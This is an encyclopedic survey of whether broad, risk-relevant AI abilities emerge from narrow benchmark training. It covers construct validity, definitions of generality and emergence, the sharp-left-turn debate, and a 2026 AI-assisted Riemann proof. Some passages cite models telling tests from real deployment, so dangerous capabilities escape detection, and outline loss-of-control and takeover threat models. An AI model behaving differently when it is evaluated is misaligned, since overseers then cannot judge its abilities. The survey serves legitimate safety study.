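# Whether general AI capabilities that matter for catastrophic risk emerge from narrow, benchmark-measured skills

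## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) safety have not settled whether broad, dangerous abilities emerge from narrow, testable skills. Developers train AI models largely on tasks that a program can score, and compare them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Catastrophic risk (the risk of harm on the scale of mass deaths, or of a lasting loss of human control over AI) depends on what those models can do in other settings, such as an unfamiliar computer network or a laboratory where an experiment has just failed.

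AI benchmark scores have risen fast. According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), the best models now correctly answer about 95% of the questions on GPQA Diamond, a test of doctoral-level science, up from 36% in 2023. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, the top score rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. These gains may mean that models have become generally capable, or only that developers have become good at building models that pass this kind of test. The two interpretations lead to different expectations about hacking, weapons and AI research. Choosing between them requires understanding how developers build and test models, and what people mean by "general" and "emergent".

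### How developers build, run and grade a model

Most of the systems at issue are large language models. Each is a neural network, made of layers of simple units that pass numbers to one another through connections whose strengths are called weights. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, the network receives a stretch of text and outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The training procedure then adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, developers repeat this over billions or trillions of examples, for weeks or months. Developers find out which forms of reasoning a model has by testing it, because, as *Automation Without Understanding* (2026) points out, no systematic mathematical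 theory predicts which will appear at a given scale.

A second stage, post-training, refines the result. Part of it uses human ratings of the model's answers, and part uses reinforcement learning on problems that can be checked automatically. The model attempts a mathematics problem or a programming task, a program compares the answer with a known one or runs the code against software tests, and training makes outputs like those that passed more likely. Developers also train models to write out intermediate steps before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing share of recent progress to post-training and to extra computing power at the time of use, and a smaller share than before to sheer size. This matters here because only some work can be checked automatically. Software can be run against tests, but no program can determine within an hour whether a research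 question deserved a year's effort.

A language model by itself turns text into more text. To act, it needs a harness, the software around the model that supplies memory, tools and the format of the task. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) expresses this as an equation in which an agentic model equals a language model plus a harness. The harness writes the prompt, passes the model's output to tools such as a web browser, feeds the results back, keeps track of what has happened, and repeats the loop of reasoning, acting and observing until the task is complete. An agent's score therefore depends on both the model and the harness, and a better harness can raise it without changing the model's weights.

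A benchmark score is usually the share of tasks that the system got right. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) uses the example of continuing a sequence. Testing that skill requires writing particular sequences, the test items, and deciding what counts as an error. Three statistical conditions are familiar in the field: the items should be a representative sample, large enough, and independent of the test-taker. Contamination, the presence of test items or close copies in a model's training data, violates the independence condition.

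Even a test that meets all three conditions supports a claim only about more items of the same sort. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) distinguishes a score as a description of what happened on this sample under this procedure from a score as a measure of a capability. The second use needs further evidence about the test's content, the process that produced the answers, and how scores relate to results elsewhere. Such evidence would establish construct validity, which means that a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Benchmark designers often skip this work. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review by Bean and colleagues of 445 language-model benchmarks. More than half relied on a contested definition of what they measured or had no definition, and slightly under half came with neither an argument nor data to show that they were valid.

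### What "general" can mean

The United Nations panel defines general-purpose AI by its ability to "perform, or adapt to perform, a wide variety of tasks". This definition groups together three properties. A system has breadth if it can already perform many tasks. Its efficiency is how little experience it needs to adapt to a new task, and its fluidity is how well it copes with tasks unlike those it has done before.

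Breadth is the easiest term to define. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, assign each model M a performance f(M, t) between 0 and 1 on every task t, and define the model's generality as its expected performance, E[f(M, t)], when t is drawn at random from a distribution Q of tasks. A model's generality therefore depends on the choice of Q. A benchmark average estimates breadth only if the benchmark's tasks resemble a random sample from Q, and nobody has a list of the tasks that matter for catastrophe or their proper weights.

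An average also hides the pattern of failure, since one model may fail on trivial tasks and another on the hardest, yet both have the same mean. Dhar and colleagues therefore also plot success against difficulty, and they propose the reciprocal of that curve's spread as a direct measure of generality. It measures regularity but gives little information about strength, because a model that solved every trivial task and nothing else would score well.

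Their own thought experiment shows why breadth is not enough. Engineers build robots to play handball, badminton and polo. One engineer optimises only for handball and badminton, and the robot fails at polo. Another optimises for all three sports, and the robot can play them all. The second robot is broader, but the example doesn't show how well it would play tennis.

Tennis would test fluidity. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, use "generalization" in nearly this sense, for success on tasks or in situations that differ in kind from a system's earlier experience or training. Their paper is also the main source here on efficiency, which they treat as central to intelligence. In one experiment they cite, monkeys and humans learned associations between arbitrary symbols, where the right pairing depended on a hidden context. Both species reached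 the same pattern of activity across neurons in the hippocampus by trial and error, but humans who received a verbal instruction reached it in minutes.

A system can have some of these properties and entirely lack others. A scientific calculator, an example that Krakauer and colleagues use, handles many kinds of arithmetic problem better than any person, so it has modest breadth. But it learns nothing from experience, and an engineer has to build another function for any problem that its existing functions don't cover. A machine with one such routine for each of ten thousand trades would be very broad, but it would still need an engineer to add a routine for the next trade.

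Language models are harder to classify. They are broad, and although pre-training on trillions of examples is inefficient by any human standard, a finished model can often learn a task from a few examples in its prompt. Their fluidity is hard to establish because outsiders rarely know what the training data contained, and so cannot easily tell whether a task is unfamiliar to the model. "Fluid ability", the term that matters most for tests of novel puzzles, is the ability to work out an unfamiliar task from little experience, and so combines two of the properties.

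### What "emergent" can mean

In research on language models, "emergent" most often describes an ability that large models have and small ones lack, and that nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from the small models' results. Wei and colleagues gave that definition in 2022, when they reported sudden jumps in benchmark accuracy as models grew. The timing can also be unpredictable. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) found that abilities appear abruptly, at points in training that vary with the model's random initial weights. Whether an ability counts as emergent in this sense depends partly on the forecasting method, so a better method could make it predictable, and no longer emergent, without any change to the model.

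Other researchers call an ability emergent if developers did not train for it directly. Krakauer and colleagues list numerical understanding, analogical reasoning and legal reasoning among the abilities called emergent in this sense. But it is hard to say what counts as direct training. Internet text is full of worked arithmetic and legal argument, and Krakauer and colleagues suggest that training on it may have implicitly programmed such functions into the models. Once developers use reinforcement learning to reward correct mathematics, mathematical skill is no longer emergent in this sense, but an improvement in legal analysis that came with it would be. Researchers call such a side effect transfer.

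Complexity science, the study of systems with many interacting parts, has an older and more demanding definition of emergence. It means a new organisation that lets us predict what the system will do from a much shorter description. In fluid dynamics, the standard example, an engineer can predict the flow of water from a few bulk quantities and ignore the position and momentum of every molecule. For a language model, the equivalent would be a compact internal representation that covers many cases and that the model uses to produce its answers. This definition does not require surprise or a sudden jump.

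Krakauer and colleagues want to reserve the word for this last sense. Water molecules follow simple rules, and the structure of a flow forms without anyone designing it. Training, by contrast, adjusts every weight in a network to fit an enormous body of human text, so complex behaviour may only reflect complex input. Researchers therefore have to examine a network's internals as well as its behaviour. The best-known attempt is on OthelloGPT, a small model trained only on legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found a representation of the board inside it, although no one had supplied one. But a later study described the representation as a large "bag of heuristics", and Krakauer and colleagues think there is only weak evidence that it caused the model's correct predictions.

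Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, uses the term "emergent" more generously, arguing that the abilities of neural networks are emergent in the same way as phenomena in physics or biology. On this view, the ability to recognise a cat, for example, is spread across the whole network and cannot be derived from what the units do. That argument establishes that the abilities are properties of the whole, but not that anything has been compressed, since a large collection of separate tricks could also be spread across a network and be impossible to predict from its parts.

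In practice, one sense of emergence can apply without another. OthelloGPT, if the finding holds, has the internal organisation without any jump as size increases. Conversely, an internal program that works only when its last piece is in place will produce a sudden jump in scores but no new compact description. A reported jump alone is therefore poor evidence that a model has acquired a general reasoning ability, meaning one that it applies across many kinds of task, including kinds it did not train on.

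### Emergent capability and emergent intelligence

Krakauer and colleagues distinguish emergent capability from emergent intelligence. An emergent capability is competence at some task that rests on new internal organisation. Emergent intelligence is the use of such compressed representations to solve a broad range of problems, often by analogy and with little modification. Their main example is the inverse square law, which physicists carried from gravity to electrostatics, acoustics and electromagnetism. A good mathematician may be poor at sums but does "more with less" in this way, whereas a pile of calculators needs more resources to do more. In September 2025 they concluded that language models had shown emergent capability at best, and they saw little reason to expect anything else from "endless benchmark targeting".

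Kilov (2026), in *Emergence is Overrated*, replies that this standard would disqualify most human thinking, and cites a 1980 experiment by Gick and Holyoak. Participants read a story about a general who splits an army into small groups that converge on a fortress. They then had to work out how to destroy a tumour with rays without harming the surrounding tissue. The solution has the same structure, but only 3 of 15 people found it when the story was part of a memory task.

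The distinction matters for catastrophic risk because it affects how far to expect a system's competence to extend beyond tasks close to those that developers train and test on, and so how well a score on one of those tasks predicts performance on others. It offers no reassurance about the close tasks themselves, because a system can surpass every human at them without intelligence in this sense, as calculators did long ago at arithmetic.

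### The abilities at issue and two ways to be wrong

The risk-relevant capabilities discussed most often are finding and exploiting software flaws, helping to make biological weapons, and automating AI research. People concerned about loss of control also consider the ability to operate for long periods without supervision. Each capability seems to require more than one narrow skill. An intruder has to read unfamiliar code, spot a weakness, write a program that exploits it, and change course when the target reacts. A weapon-maker needs knowledge of pathogens, laboratory technique, a way to diagnose failed steps, and materials. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that AI researchers work towards ambiguous goals and may wait a long time to learn whether an idea improved a model. Their work is nearly the opposite of solving problems whose answers can be checked instantly.

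"Seems" is the right word, because the model need not supply every skill. An expert virologist might lack only one skill, which a narrow tool could provide, but a novice would rely on the model for nearly all of them. The United Nations panel singles out novices when it discusses malicious use. How general a model must be before it is dangerous therefore depends on who is using it and with what harness.

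People who judge danger from tests can make two kinds of error. The first is to miss a dangerous ability because no test brought it out. The testers may have chosen the wrong tasks, written poor prompts or used a weak harness. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that results vary so much with the examples and the prompt that it is difficult to prove with high confidence that a system lacks a dangerous ability. It adds that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

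The other error is to infer a danger from a score that means little. A model may have memorised the answers, or the test may leave out whatever makes the real task hard. In one study that the same report describes, an AI agent wrote code that worked, but people still had to put significant effort into its documentation, formatting and quality before a real project could use it. Mistakes of this kind also do harm, by restricting useful systems, directing effort at the wrong threat, and reducing attention to the next warning. A government may adopt useless or harmful measures if it acts early, or leave people exposed if it waits for proof. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this the "evidence dilemma".

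## The dispute over whether narrow training builds a general ability

People who study AI risk have long disagreed about what a system learns when developers train it on tasks they can score. If hard tasks in every field draw on one general ability, a system that masters mathematics may be close to mastering biology and hacking too. If each field needs its own skills, success in one is poor evidence about the others, and developers would have to build the dangerous abilities one at a time. Most of the arguments predate today's models, so some of their predictions can now be checked.

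### The case for a general core

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares, who later ran it, think that hard problems in different fields call on the same machinery. Designing a bridge and winning an election look unlike each other, but both require an accurate model of something and a search for actions that would change it in the right way. Soares gave a short statement of the argument in a 2022 essay. As premises and a conclusion, it runs roughly like this:

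1. Hard tasks in different fields reward many of the same ways of thinking accurately and usefully.
2. A simple logical structure underlies those ways of thinking, so one mechanism can supply them in every field.
3. Training pushes a system towards whatever works across many of its tasks.
4. A system that trains on enough hard tasks will therefore acquire the mechanism, and will then do well in fields far from its training.

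Soares compares the structure to arithmetic, where a few laws account for countless facts about pooling and sharing apples. He describes good capabilities as an "attractor well", meaning that training leads to them from many starting points. He sees no similar well for goals, so he expects a system's abilities, but not its good behaviour, to spread to new fields. He calls this moment the "sharp left turn". It doesn't require an AI that rewrites its own code, since humans outstripped the other animals without being able to redesign their brains.

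Human evolution is the main evidence that narrow training can build a general ability. Natural selection rewarded our ancestors for surviving and reproducing, not for engineering. Yet their descendants landed on the Moon, without generations of selection for skill at rocket engineering. Chimpanzees, whose ancestors separated from ours several million years ago, build nothing comparable. Soares adds that the airspeed, altitude and cargo capacity achieved by life on Earth began to climb steeply when humans arrived.

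This analogy shows that a process that selects for one set of tasks can produce a creature that can do very different ones. It is much weaker evidence that training will usually have this result. Octopuses, crows and elephants also face varied and difficult problems, and selection has worked on their lineages for as long as on ours, but only our lineage developed physics. If there is a point past which selection leads to general ability, nearly every species has failed to reach it. Something particular to humans, such as language, may have brought our ancestors to that point, but then that would explain our general ability better than hard tasks in general would.

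The Moon landing also involved a great deal of training. Humans did not evolve to build rockets, but the engineers had spent years learning methods that other people had worked out over centuries. A person who grew up without any of this education would not design a rocket. So the human case shows that people can learn unfamiliar fields when they have extensive teaching, which is a weaker claim than saying they can be competent in fields they have never been trained in.

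People have also wrongly supposed in the past that a hard task needs general intelligence. In September 2021 the AI researcher Richard Ngo debated this with Yudkowsky in a shared document, which Ngo wrote and Yudkowsky and others annotated. Ngo began with chess, which people once considered the pinnacle of human reasoning, but the algorithm that mastered it was essentially useless for real-world tasks. The same was true of Go, the video games StarCraft and Dota, and the prediction of how proteins fold, although Go needed more flexible learning methods. Humans use a general ability to solve these problems, but solving them doesn't require one.

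A defender of the general core can answer that each of those systems was trained on only one task. As the number of tasks grows, separate tricks take up more of a network's capacity than a common mechanism would, so training should favour the mechanism. That is plausible, but how soon it happens depends on how much capacity the network has for tricks, and large networks have a lot. The "bag of heuristics" that researchers described in OthelloGPT suggests that a network may rely on tricks even within one simple board game.

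Soares admits that the argument is hard to test in advance. He expects that most of the warning has already arrived, so people who doubt him now will probably go on doubting until it is too late. He could change his mind if he gained a technical understanding of intelligence or saw systems pass certain capability thresholds without a sharp left turn, but he says only that he hopes to recognise those thresholds when he sees them. Yudkowsky told Ngo that he would not publicly list what GPT-like systems lack, because a correct and convincing list would help people build more dangerous ones. That may be prudent, but it means outsiders cannot assess the most specific part of his case.

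### Ngo's continuum

Ngo thinks that memorising patterns and general intelligence lie at two ends of one spectrum, and that a system can move along it by degrees. His argument has these steps:

1. To memorise more and more patterns, a system has to represent them abstractly and infer some parts from others.
2. When the patterns come from the real world, the abstractions gradually add up to a model of the world.
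3. Humans went from an ape's intelligence to science without any major change in the brain's underlying algorithms.
4. AI systems can therefore also become general gradually, without a sudden change in how they think.

Multiplication illustrates the first step. A table of the products of all pairs of two-digit numbers has 8,100 entries, and a table for three-digit numbers has 810,000. A system with limited memory soon does better by learning long multiplication, which covers both. Soares relies on the same pressure towards compact methods, but he and Ngo disagree about whether these methods arrive piecemeal, one for each family of patterns, or as a single mechanism that transforms everything at once.

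Yudkowsky replied that one can accept the continuum and still doubt that GPT-like networks will get far enough along it. Earlier kinds of network, he argued, had also learned shallow patterns and then had trouble with deeper ones. The current kind might likewise need vastly more patterns than a human does to reach the same depth, and stall before it gets there. The disagreement is therefore largely about how far one type of network can go with the data that exists. Ngo conceded that his view deserves less credit because he formed it after the fact, having been closer to Yudkowsky's position before the GPT models appeared.

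Ngo's argument depends mostly on his claim that human and chimpanzee brains are too similar, and the time since the two lineages split too short, for evolution to have given humans a major new algorithm. He attributes the difference in ability to larger brains, a richer cultural environment, and a range of small adaptations that help humans learn from one another. On this account, chimpanzees have a fair amount of general intelligence, but their evolution did not direct it towards economically useful skills. Culture accumulates only if each generation copies the last very accurately. Once it accumulates, selection starts to favour individuals who can apply their intelligence to technology.

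The similarity of the brains isn't decisive, because anatomy is a crude guide to what a brain computes and a small change in wiring might matter a great deal. Culture can't be the whole explanation either. In the 1930s the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg raised a young chimpanzee, Gua, alongside their infant son, and Gua learned to respond to many spoken phrases but never learned to speak. Ngo's account is consistent with this because it includes small adaptations. But a defender of the general core could say that these "small adaptations" are themselves the missing piece of the mechanism, and the evidence from apes doesn't settle which description is better.

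If Ngo is right about humans, one reason to expect a sudden leap in AI disappears. Humans gained enormously when they began to accumulate culture, but language models learn from human culture from the start, so they cannot make the same leap later. Carl Shulman, who also commented on the document, pointed out that AI could still improve suddenly in other ways. Fewer errors at each step could let a system complete much longer chains of reasoning, and AI systems might share what they learn in ways that people cannot. Beth Barnes questioned the comparison with humans, because predicting the world may be much more similar to influencing it than surviving among chimpanzees is to doing science. In that case, an AI would have a shorter distance to cover than our ancestors did.

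Ngo had earlier described two routes by which AI might come to do many things. On the task-based route, developers train a system on each task they want it to do, and it can do only those tasks. On the generalisation-based route, they train it on something broad, and it develops cognitive skills that let it learn new tasks quickly. François Chollet, who designed the ARC puzzles, defines intelligence in a similar way, as efficiency in acquiring new skills. In 2020 most AI systems were task-based, while humans and GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of that year, were examples of the generalisation-based route. Some jobs seem to require the second route because there is so little data to train on. For example, developers can't train a system to be a chief executive by having it run thousands of companies and learn from their failures.

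The boundary between narrow and broad training is loose because it depends on what counts as one task. Programming could count as a single task or several thousand. Today's language models also combine both kinds of training, with broad pre-training and reinforcement learning that concentrates on particular kinds of problems with checkable solutions. A high score in mathematics is not enough by itself to determine which stage produced it.

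Ngo expected most of the danger to come from open-ended reinforcement learning, in which a system pursues long-term goals in a rich environment. He thought this was far off, because feedback from the real world is slow and sufficiently rich artificial environments are hard to make. Yudkowsky disagreed about the environments. He expected developers to have enough challenges for their systems, because posing a hard problem usually takes less effort than solving it.

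### Broad competence without a general agent

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, questioned whether generality has to be inside one system. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argued that AI would more likely develop as a large collection of services. Each service does a bounded job, such as translating a document or proposing a circuit design, with limited time and resources, and then stops. AI research also consists of such jobs, including writing code, preparing data and testing new architectures. Once services can do those, the collection can build a new service whenever someone has a new task. Drexler concludes that AI could come to do practically everything people want done without anyone building a single agent that pursues its own goals across all fields.

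The machine with ten thousand routines for ten thousand trades still needed an engineer to add the next one, and Drexler proposes automating that engineer. But this raises the original question again, because the service that builds other services must handle trades that are new to it. If it can do so from a little data, it has the fluidity that the argument was supposed to do without. If it needs a large new body of data each time, the collection of services will be slow to expand into trades where data is scarce, such as the chief executive's.

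Yudkowsky raised a related objection when Ngo suggested an AI that produces plans or answers without acting on them. He replied that such a system becomes an agent as soon as somebody adds a switch that sends its output to a motor. He also asked which restricted set of questions would be enough to save the world without requiring an internal engine that generalises dangerously. His point about the switch has held up, since a harness now turns a language model's output into actions.

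Since 2019, Drexler's picture of AI as many specialised services has described how people use these systems better than how developers make them. Companies largely sell AI for bounded tasks, with a separate session for each job. But the same network usually translates, writes code and summarises legal documents, because training on everything at once worked better than most people had expected. Even without a general agent, a world of services could be dangerous, since a malicious person could use one service to find a software flaw and another to exploit it.

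### The sceptics

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who criticised AI research from the 1960s onwards, thought that AI researchers kept committing the "first-step fallacy", a name he took from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012) describes it as the assumption that early successes lie on a continuous path to human-level intelligence, so that any improvement counts as progress. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the Moon. The early programs worked in small, tidy domains where the programmers had already decided which facts were relevant. Outside such domains, a system has to work out for itself what is relevant, and Dreyfus thought that more success inside them would not produce that ability.

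In *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), Melanie Mitchell, who also co-wrote *Large Language Models and Emergence*, describes four fallacies. The first is the belief that narrow intelligence is on a continuum with general intelligence. Commentators had greeted IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, then its quiz program Watson, and then GPT-3 as steps towards general AI. Mitchell argues that the unexpected obstacle each time is common sense, the vast and mostly unspoken knowledge of how objects and people behave.

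Dreyfus and Mitchell are right that success on narrow tasks doesn't show that AI is approaching general intelligence, just as climbing higher up a tree doesn't show that a monkey is on its way to the Moon. But the flaw in the inference doesn't prove that narrow progress will fall short. One way to tell would be to look at whether the successes are becoming broader. Deep Blue could play only chess, whereas language models can discuss chess, write software and summarise a contract, and developers did not build a separate program for each. The monkey comparison doesn't account for this gain in breadth. Mitchell could fairly reply that a very broad collection of learned patterns may still lack common sense. This is a factual disagreement with Ngo, who expects that learning enough patterns about the world gradually produces common sense.

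Two arguments from 2026 go further and question whether general intelligence can be measured on a single scale. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Kendra Chilson and the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel define general intelligence as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals in a wide range of environments, and argue that no single quantity can represent it without arbitrary choices. They expect AI to be "strange", combining superhuman ability with errors that few people would make. On this view, a foolish mistake is weak evidence that a system lacks great general ability, and a brilliant result on one kind of test doesn't justify conclusions about other kinds.

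Dhar and colleagues' measure of generality has the same problem, because it depends on the choice of tasks. Scores on different tasks can still be related, just as taller people tend to be heavier even though no formula for combining height and weight into "size" is uniquely correct. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument does count against judging how dangerous AI is by how close it is to "human level", because a system may be much worse than most people at everyday tasks but much better at finding flaws in software.

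Goldfeder, LeCun and colleagues, in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), argue that human generality is an illusion. Evolution fitted us to the tasks that mattered for survival, and we seem general to ourselves partly because we rarely notice the tasks we are hopeless at. They would rather judge AI by how quickly it can learn to exceed humans at things that matter. If they are right, the evolution analogy loses some of its force, because evolution produced a specialised bundle of abilities rather than a core that works everywhere. But this does little to reduce concern about catastrophic risk, since those abilities were enough to build nuclear weapons and an AI that had them would be general enough to be dangerous.

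### The Riemann hypothesis as a test

In their 2021 exchange, Ngo and Yudkowsky made predictions specific enough to compare with events. Ngo expected AI systems to outdo people at proving theorems, writing software, much other office work and a good deal of science while still far from general, as they had at chess and Go. He supposed that Yudkowsky would disagree. Yudkowsky answered that he was "pretty fine with something proving the Riemann Hypothesis before the world ends", but not so fine with an AI designing nanomachinery that could be built by factories made by proteins. He called these different orders of problem and saw a route to decisive power over the world only from the second.

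The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero. Those points determine how regularly the prime numbers are spread. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The Lean and Mathlib communities (2026), in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, certified it the next day, after several independent checking programs had accepted it. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran his own check of all 175,187 files and found no errors.

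Claude is a large language model, as Yates (2026) notes in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, and so a very different kind of system from a chess engine. It worked with Levent Alpöge, whose letter is quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Alpöge says he had them on the way to combining two quite different ideas, both present in a simplified "toy" setting, and guided the work to the right analogous case, after which Claude began to leave him in awe. His timeline runs from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a related result, to 16 November. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a *Quanta Magazine* report that contrasts these months of expert guidance with OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt.

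An earlier attempt suggests that guidance mattered. In August 2026 Anthropic described how an unreleased research version of Claude had tried and failed to prove the hypothesis, though it improved a related result. A better model, Alpöge, or ideas that appeared between the two attempts may have contributed to the successful proof, and there is no way yet to tell how much each did.

Ngo was right about theorem-proving. An AI system did most of the final part of a proof that mathematicians had failed to complete for more than 160 years, and no catastrophe came first. But he had extrapolated from single-task systems, and the system that succeeded can do many things. It is far broader than any program on his list of grand challenges, but the proof doesn't show how well it handles unfamiliar tasks outside mathematics, so whether it is "far from general" depends on which sense of "general" is meant.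 Ngo's other idea, the continuum, fits the outcome better, since a system that gradually learns patterns from everything humans write should become good at mathematics and broad at the same time.

For Yudkowsky the result is compatible with what he said in 2021, but he earns little credit for it, because he had only allowed for such a proof and had not predicted one. The standard rule for weighing evidence makes this exact. For two theories A and B,

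odds of A against B after the proof = odds before × P(proof given A) ÷ P(proof given B).

If a proof before catastrophe was about equally likely under both theories, the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the proof barely changes the odds. This is roughly the case for Ngo's and Yudkowsky's theories. The timing doesn't favor either theory, because neither man had predicted a date. It did surprise nearly everyone else. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

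Yudkowsky's reaction in November 2026 was more alarmed than his 2021 remark might have suggested. In a post that Mowshowitz reproduces, he called the hypothesis the one mathematical result that people had named in advance as a "coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". He compared the proof to a private company announcing that it had made a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%. That is below weapons grade, but the process that produced it might go further. The two statements don't strictly contradict each other, because a warning is useful only if it comes before the danger, and he now worries about the methods behind the proof. He expects those methods to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", including the improvement of AI itself.

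There is still a tension in his position. In 2021 he placed theorem-proving and nanotechnology in different orders of difficulty, but in the same document Ngo reported him as arguing that very good theorem-proving is closer to influencing the world than people expect. The proof is a serious warning about everything else if the two are close, but mainly a warning about other computer-checkable work if they are far apart. The 2026 post leans towards the second reading, but adds that AI research may be partly checkable. As of early December 2026, no AI system is known to have designed the kind of nanomachinery he described, so the nanotechnology half of his prediction remains open.

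The proof is stronger evidence against the idea that language models can only recombine what they have memorised. In a March interview that Williams quotes, Tao said that mathematicians prize such problems because a solution should need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas. Alpöge's letter describes something like this. An older argument by the mathematician Sergei Stepanov settles a version of the hypothesis for function fields, but one of its ingredients has no obvious counterpart among the whole numbers. Claude proposed how long a chain of other constructions would have to be to replace that ingredient. Krakauer and colleagues asked for this kind of analogy when they distinguished emergent intelligence from mere capability, but they also wanted it to be achieved with little effort, and this one took 17 million lines. Alpöge expects mathematicians to simplify the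 proof massively. Until they do, it will be hard to tell how much of it rests on a compact idea and how much on a huge amount of competent work.

Dreyfus and Mitchell can accept all of this, because their doubts concern situations in which someone must first decide what matters, and Alpöge made at least some of those decisions here. In Lean, the rules are complete, there is no irrelevant information, and a program checks every step. Williams considers the possibility that AI will solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Chilson and Schwitzgebel would call this strange intelligence. Drexler could point out that proving a stated theorem is a bounded service, although a general-purpose model performed it.

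Knowing how Claude was trained would make the result more informative. If its skill came mostly from long practice on checkable proofs, then training on specific tasks can achieve more than almost anyone had supposed, and the remaining question is how much real-world work a computer can check. If it came mostly from broad training on text, the case for a general ability is stronger, and similar results should follow in fields where the model had little practice. A comparable success in biology or engineering, by a model whose developers had not trained it for that field, would support Soares's view much more than another theorem would.

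## Sudden jumps in test scores

Soares expects an AI system's abilities to spread to new fields all at once, while Ngo expects them to build up gradually. Some test scores stayed flat as language models grew and then rose sharply, which seemed to offer evidence on this question. Since 2022 researchers have argued about whether those jumps reflect sudden changes in the models' abilities or only the way the tests are scored.

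### From chance to well above it

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues plotted language models' test scores against the amount of computation used to train them. The models came from five families, including GPT-3 and Google's LaMDA and PaLM. On many tests, models did no better than guessing until they reached some critical size, after which scores rose well above chance.

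One arithmetic test covered three-digit sums and two-digit multiplication. GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training computation, then their scores jumped at 13 billion weights. LaMDA's scores jumped at 68 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion weights or fewer scored no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better. Some methods of using a model also had a threshold. For example, prompting a model to write out its intermediate steps helped only at around 100 billion weights.

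Flat scores across model sizes had already misled researchers. The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion weights, did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected the model's design or training objective, and suggested training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. PaLM, with 540 billion weights, later beat chance on the test without such a change. Wei and colleagues warned that if useful abilities could emerge without warning, so could risks.

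The critical size for a task can differ between model families. A PaLM model with 62 billion weights beat chance on 14 tests where much larger LaMDA and GPT-3 models had not, possibly because it learned from better data. Wei and colleagues also acknowledged that some tests give credit only for an exactly right answer, which could hide gradual progress. On six tests with jumps, they found that small models were already giving more probability to the right answer while their scores stayed flat. They thought this could be only part of the explanation, since jumps also appeared on multiple-choice tests.

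### How scoring can turn a smooth rise into a jump

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo expressed that suspicion mathematically in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* Their calculation starts from a model's loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text. For a single token, the loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. Average loss falls smoothly as models grow, so p should rise smoothly too.

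Now suppose that an answer is L tokens long and that the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others. It gets the first two right with probability p × p, the first three with probability p × p × p, and the whole answer with probability p multiplied by itself L times:

exact-match score ≈ p^L.

A less strict measure is the number of wrong tokens, which averages L × (1 − p). For a ten-token answer, the two measures compare as follows:

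| Chance that each token is right | Exact-match score | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.6 | 0.6% | 4 |
| 0.7 | 2.8% | 3 |
| 0.8 | 10.7% | 2 |
| 0.9 | 34.9% | 1 |

Each row removes one error from the average answer. The first improvement adds half a percentage point to the exact-match score, and the last adds 24 points. A short test makes the jump look even sharper. A model whose true score is 0.1% has about a 90% chance of scoring zero on a 100-question test, so it will seem to lack the ability altogether.

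Errors aren't independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge. For example, one mistake in carrying can spoil several digits. When errors cluster like this, they spoil fewer answers, so the exact-match score is higher than p^L. The formula is therefore a guide to the shape of the curve rather than to exact scores.

Jumps on multiple-choice tests need a slightly different explanation, because the answer is a single letter. A model gets the mark only if it gives the correct option more probability than any other. If a wrong option has 35%, a model could raise the correct option from 10% to 30% and gain nothing, then gain the full mark by raising it to 36%. If the correct option becomes the most probable on many questions at a similar model size, the total score jumps.

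To test the explanation, Schaeffer and colleagues gave two arithmetic tasks to the GPT-3 family. As the models got larger, accuracy on the longer answers jumped, but the number of wrong digits in those answers fell smoothly. With a larger set of questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. The researchers also reviewed the jumps others had reported on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, and found that over 92% involved exact match or multiple-choice marking. Finally, they produced a jump themselves, using simple networks that compress and reconstruct images. The networks improved steadily with size, but seemed to acquire the ability suddenly when the researchers counted only the images whose error fell below a fixed cutoff.

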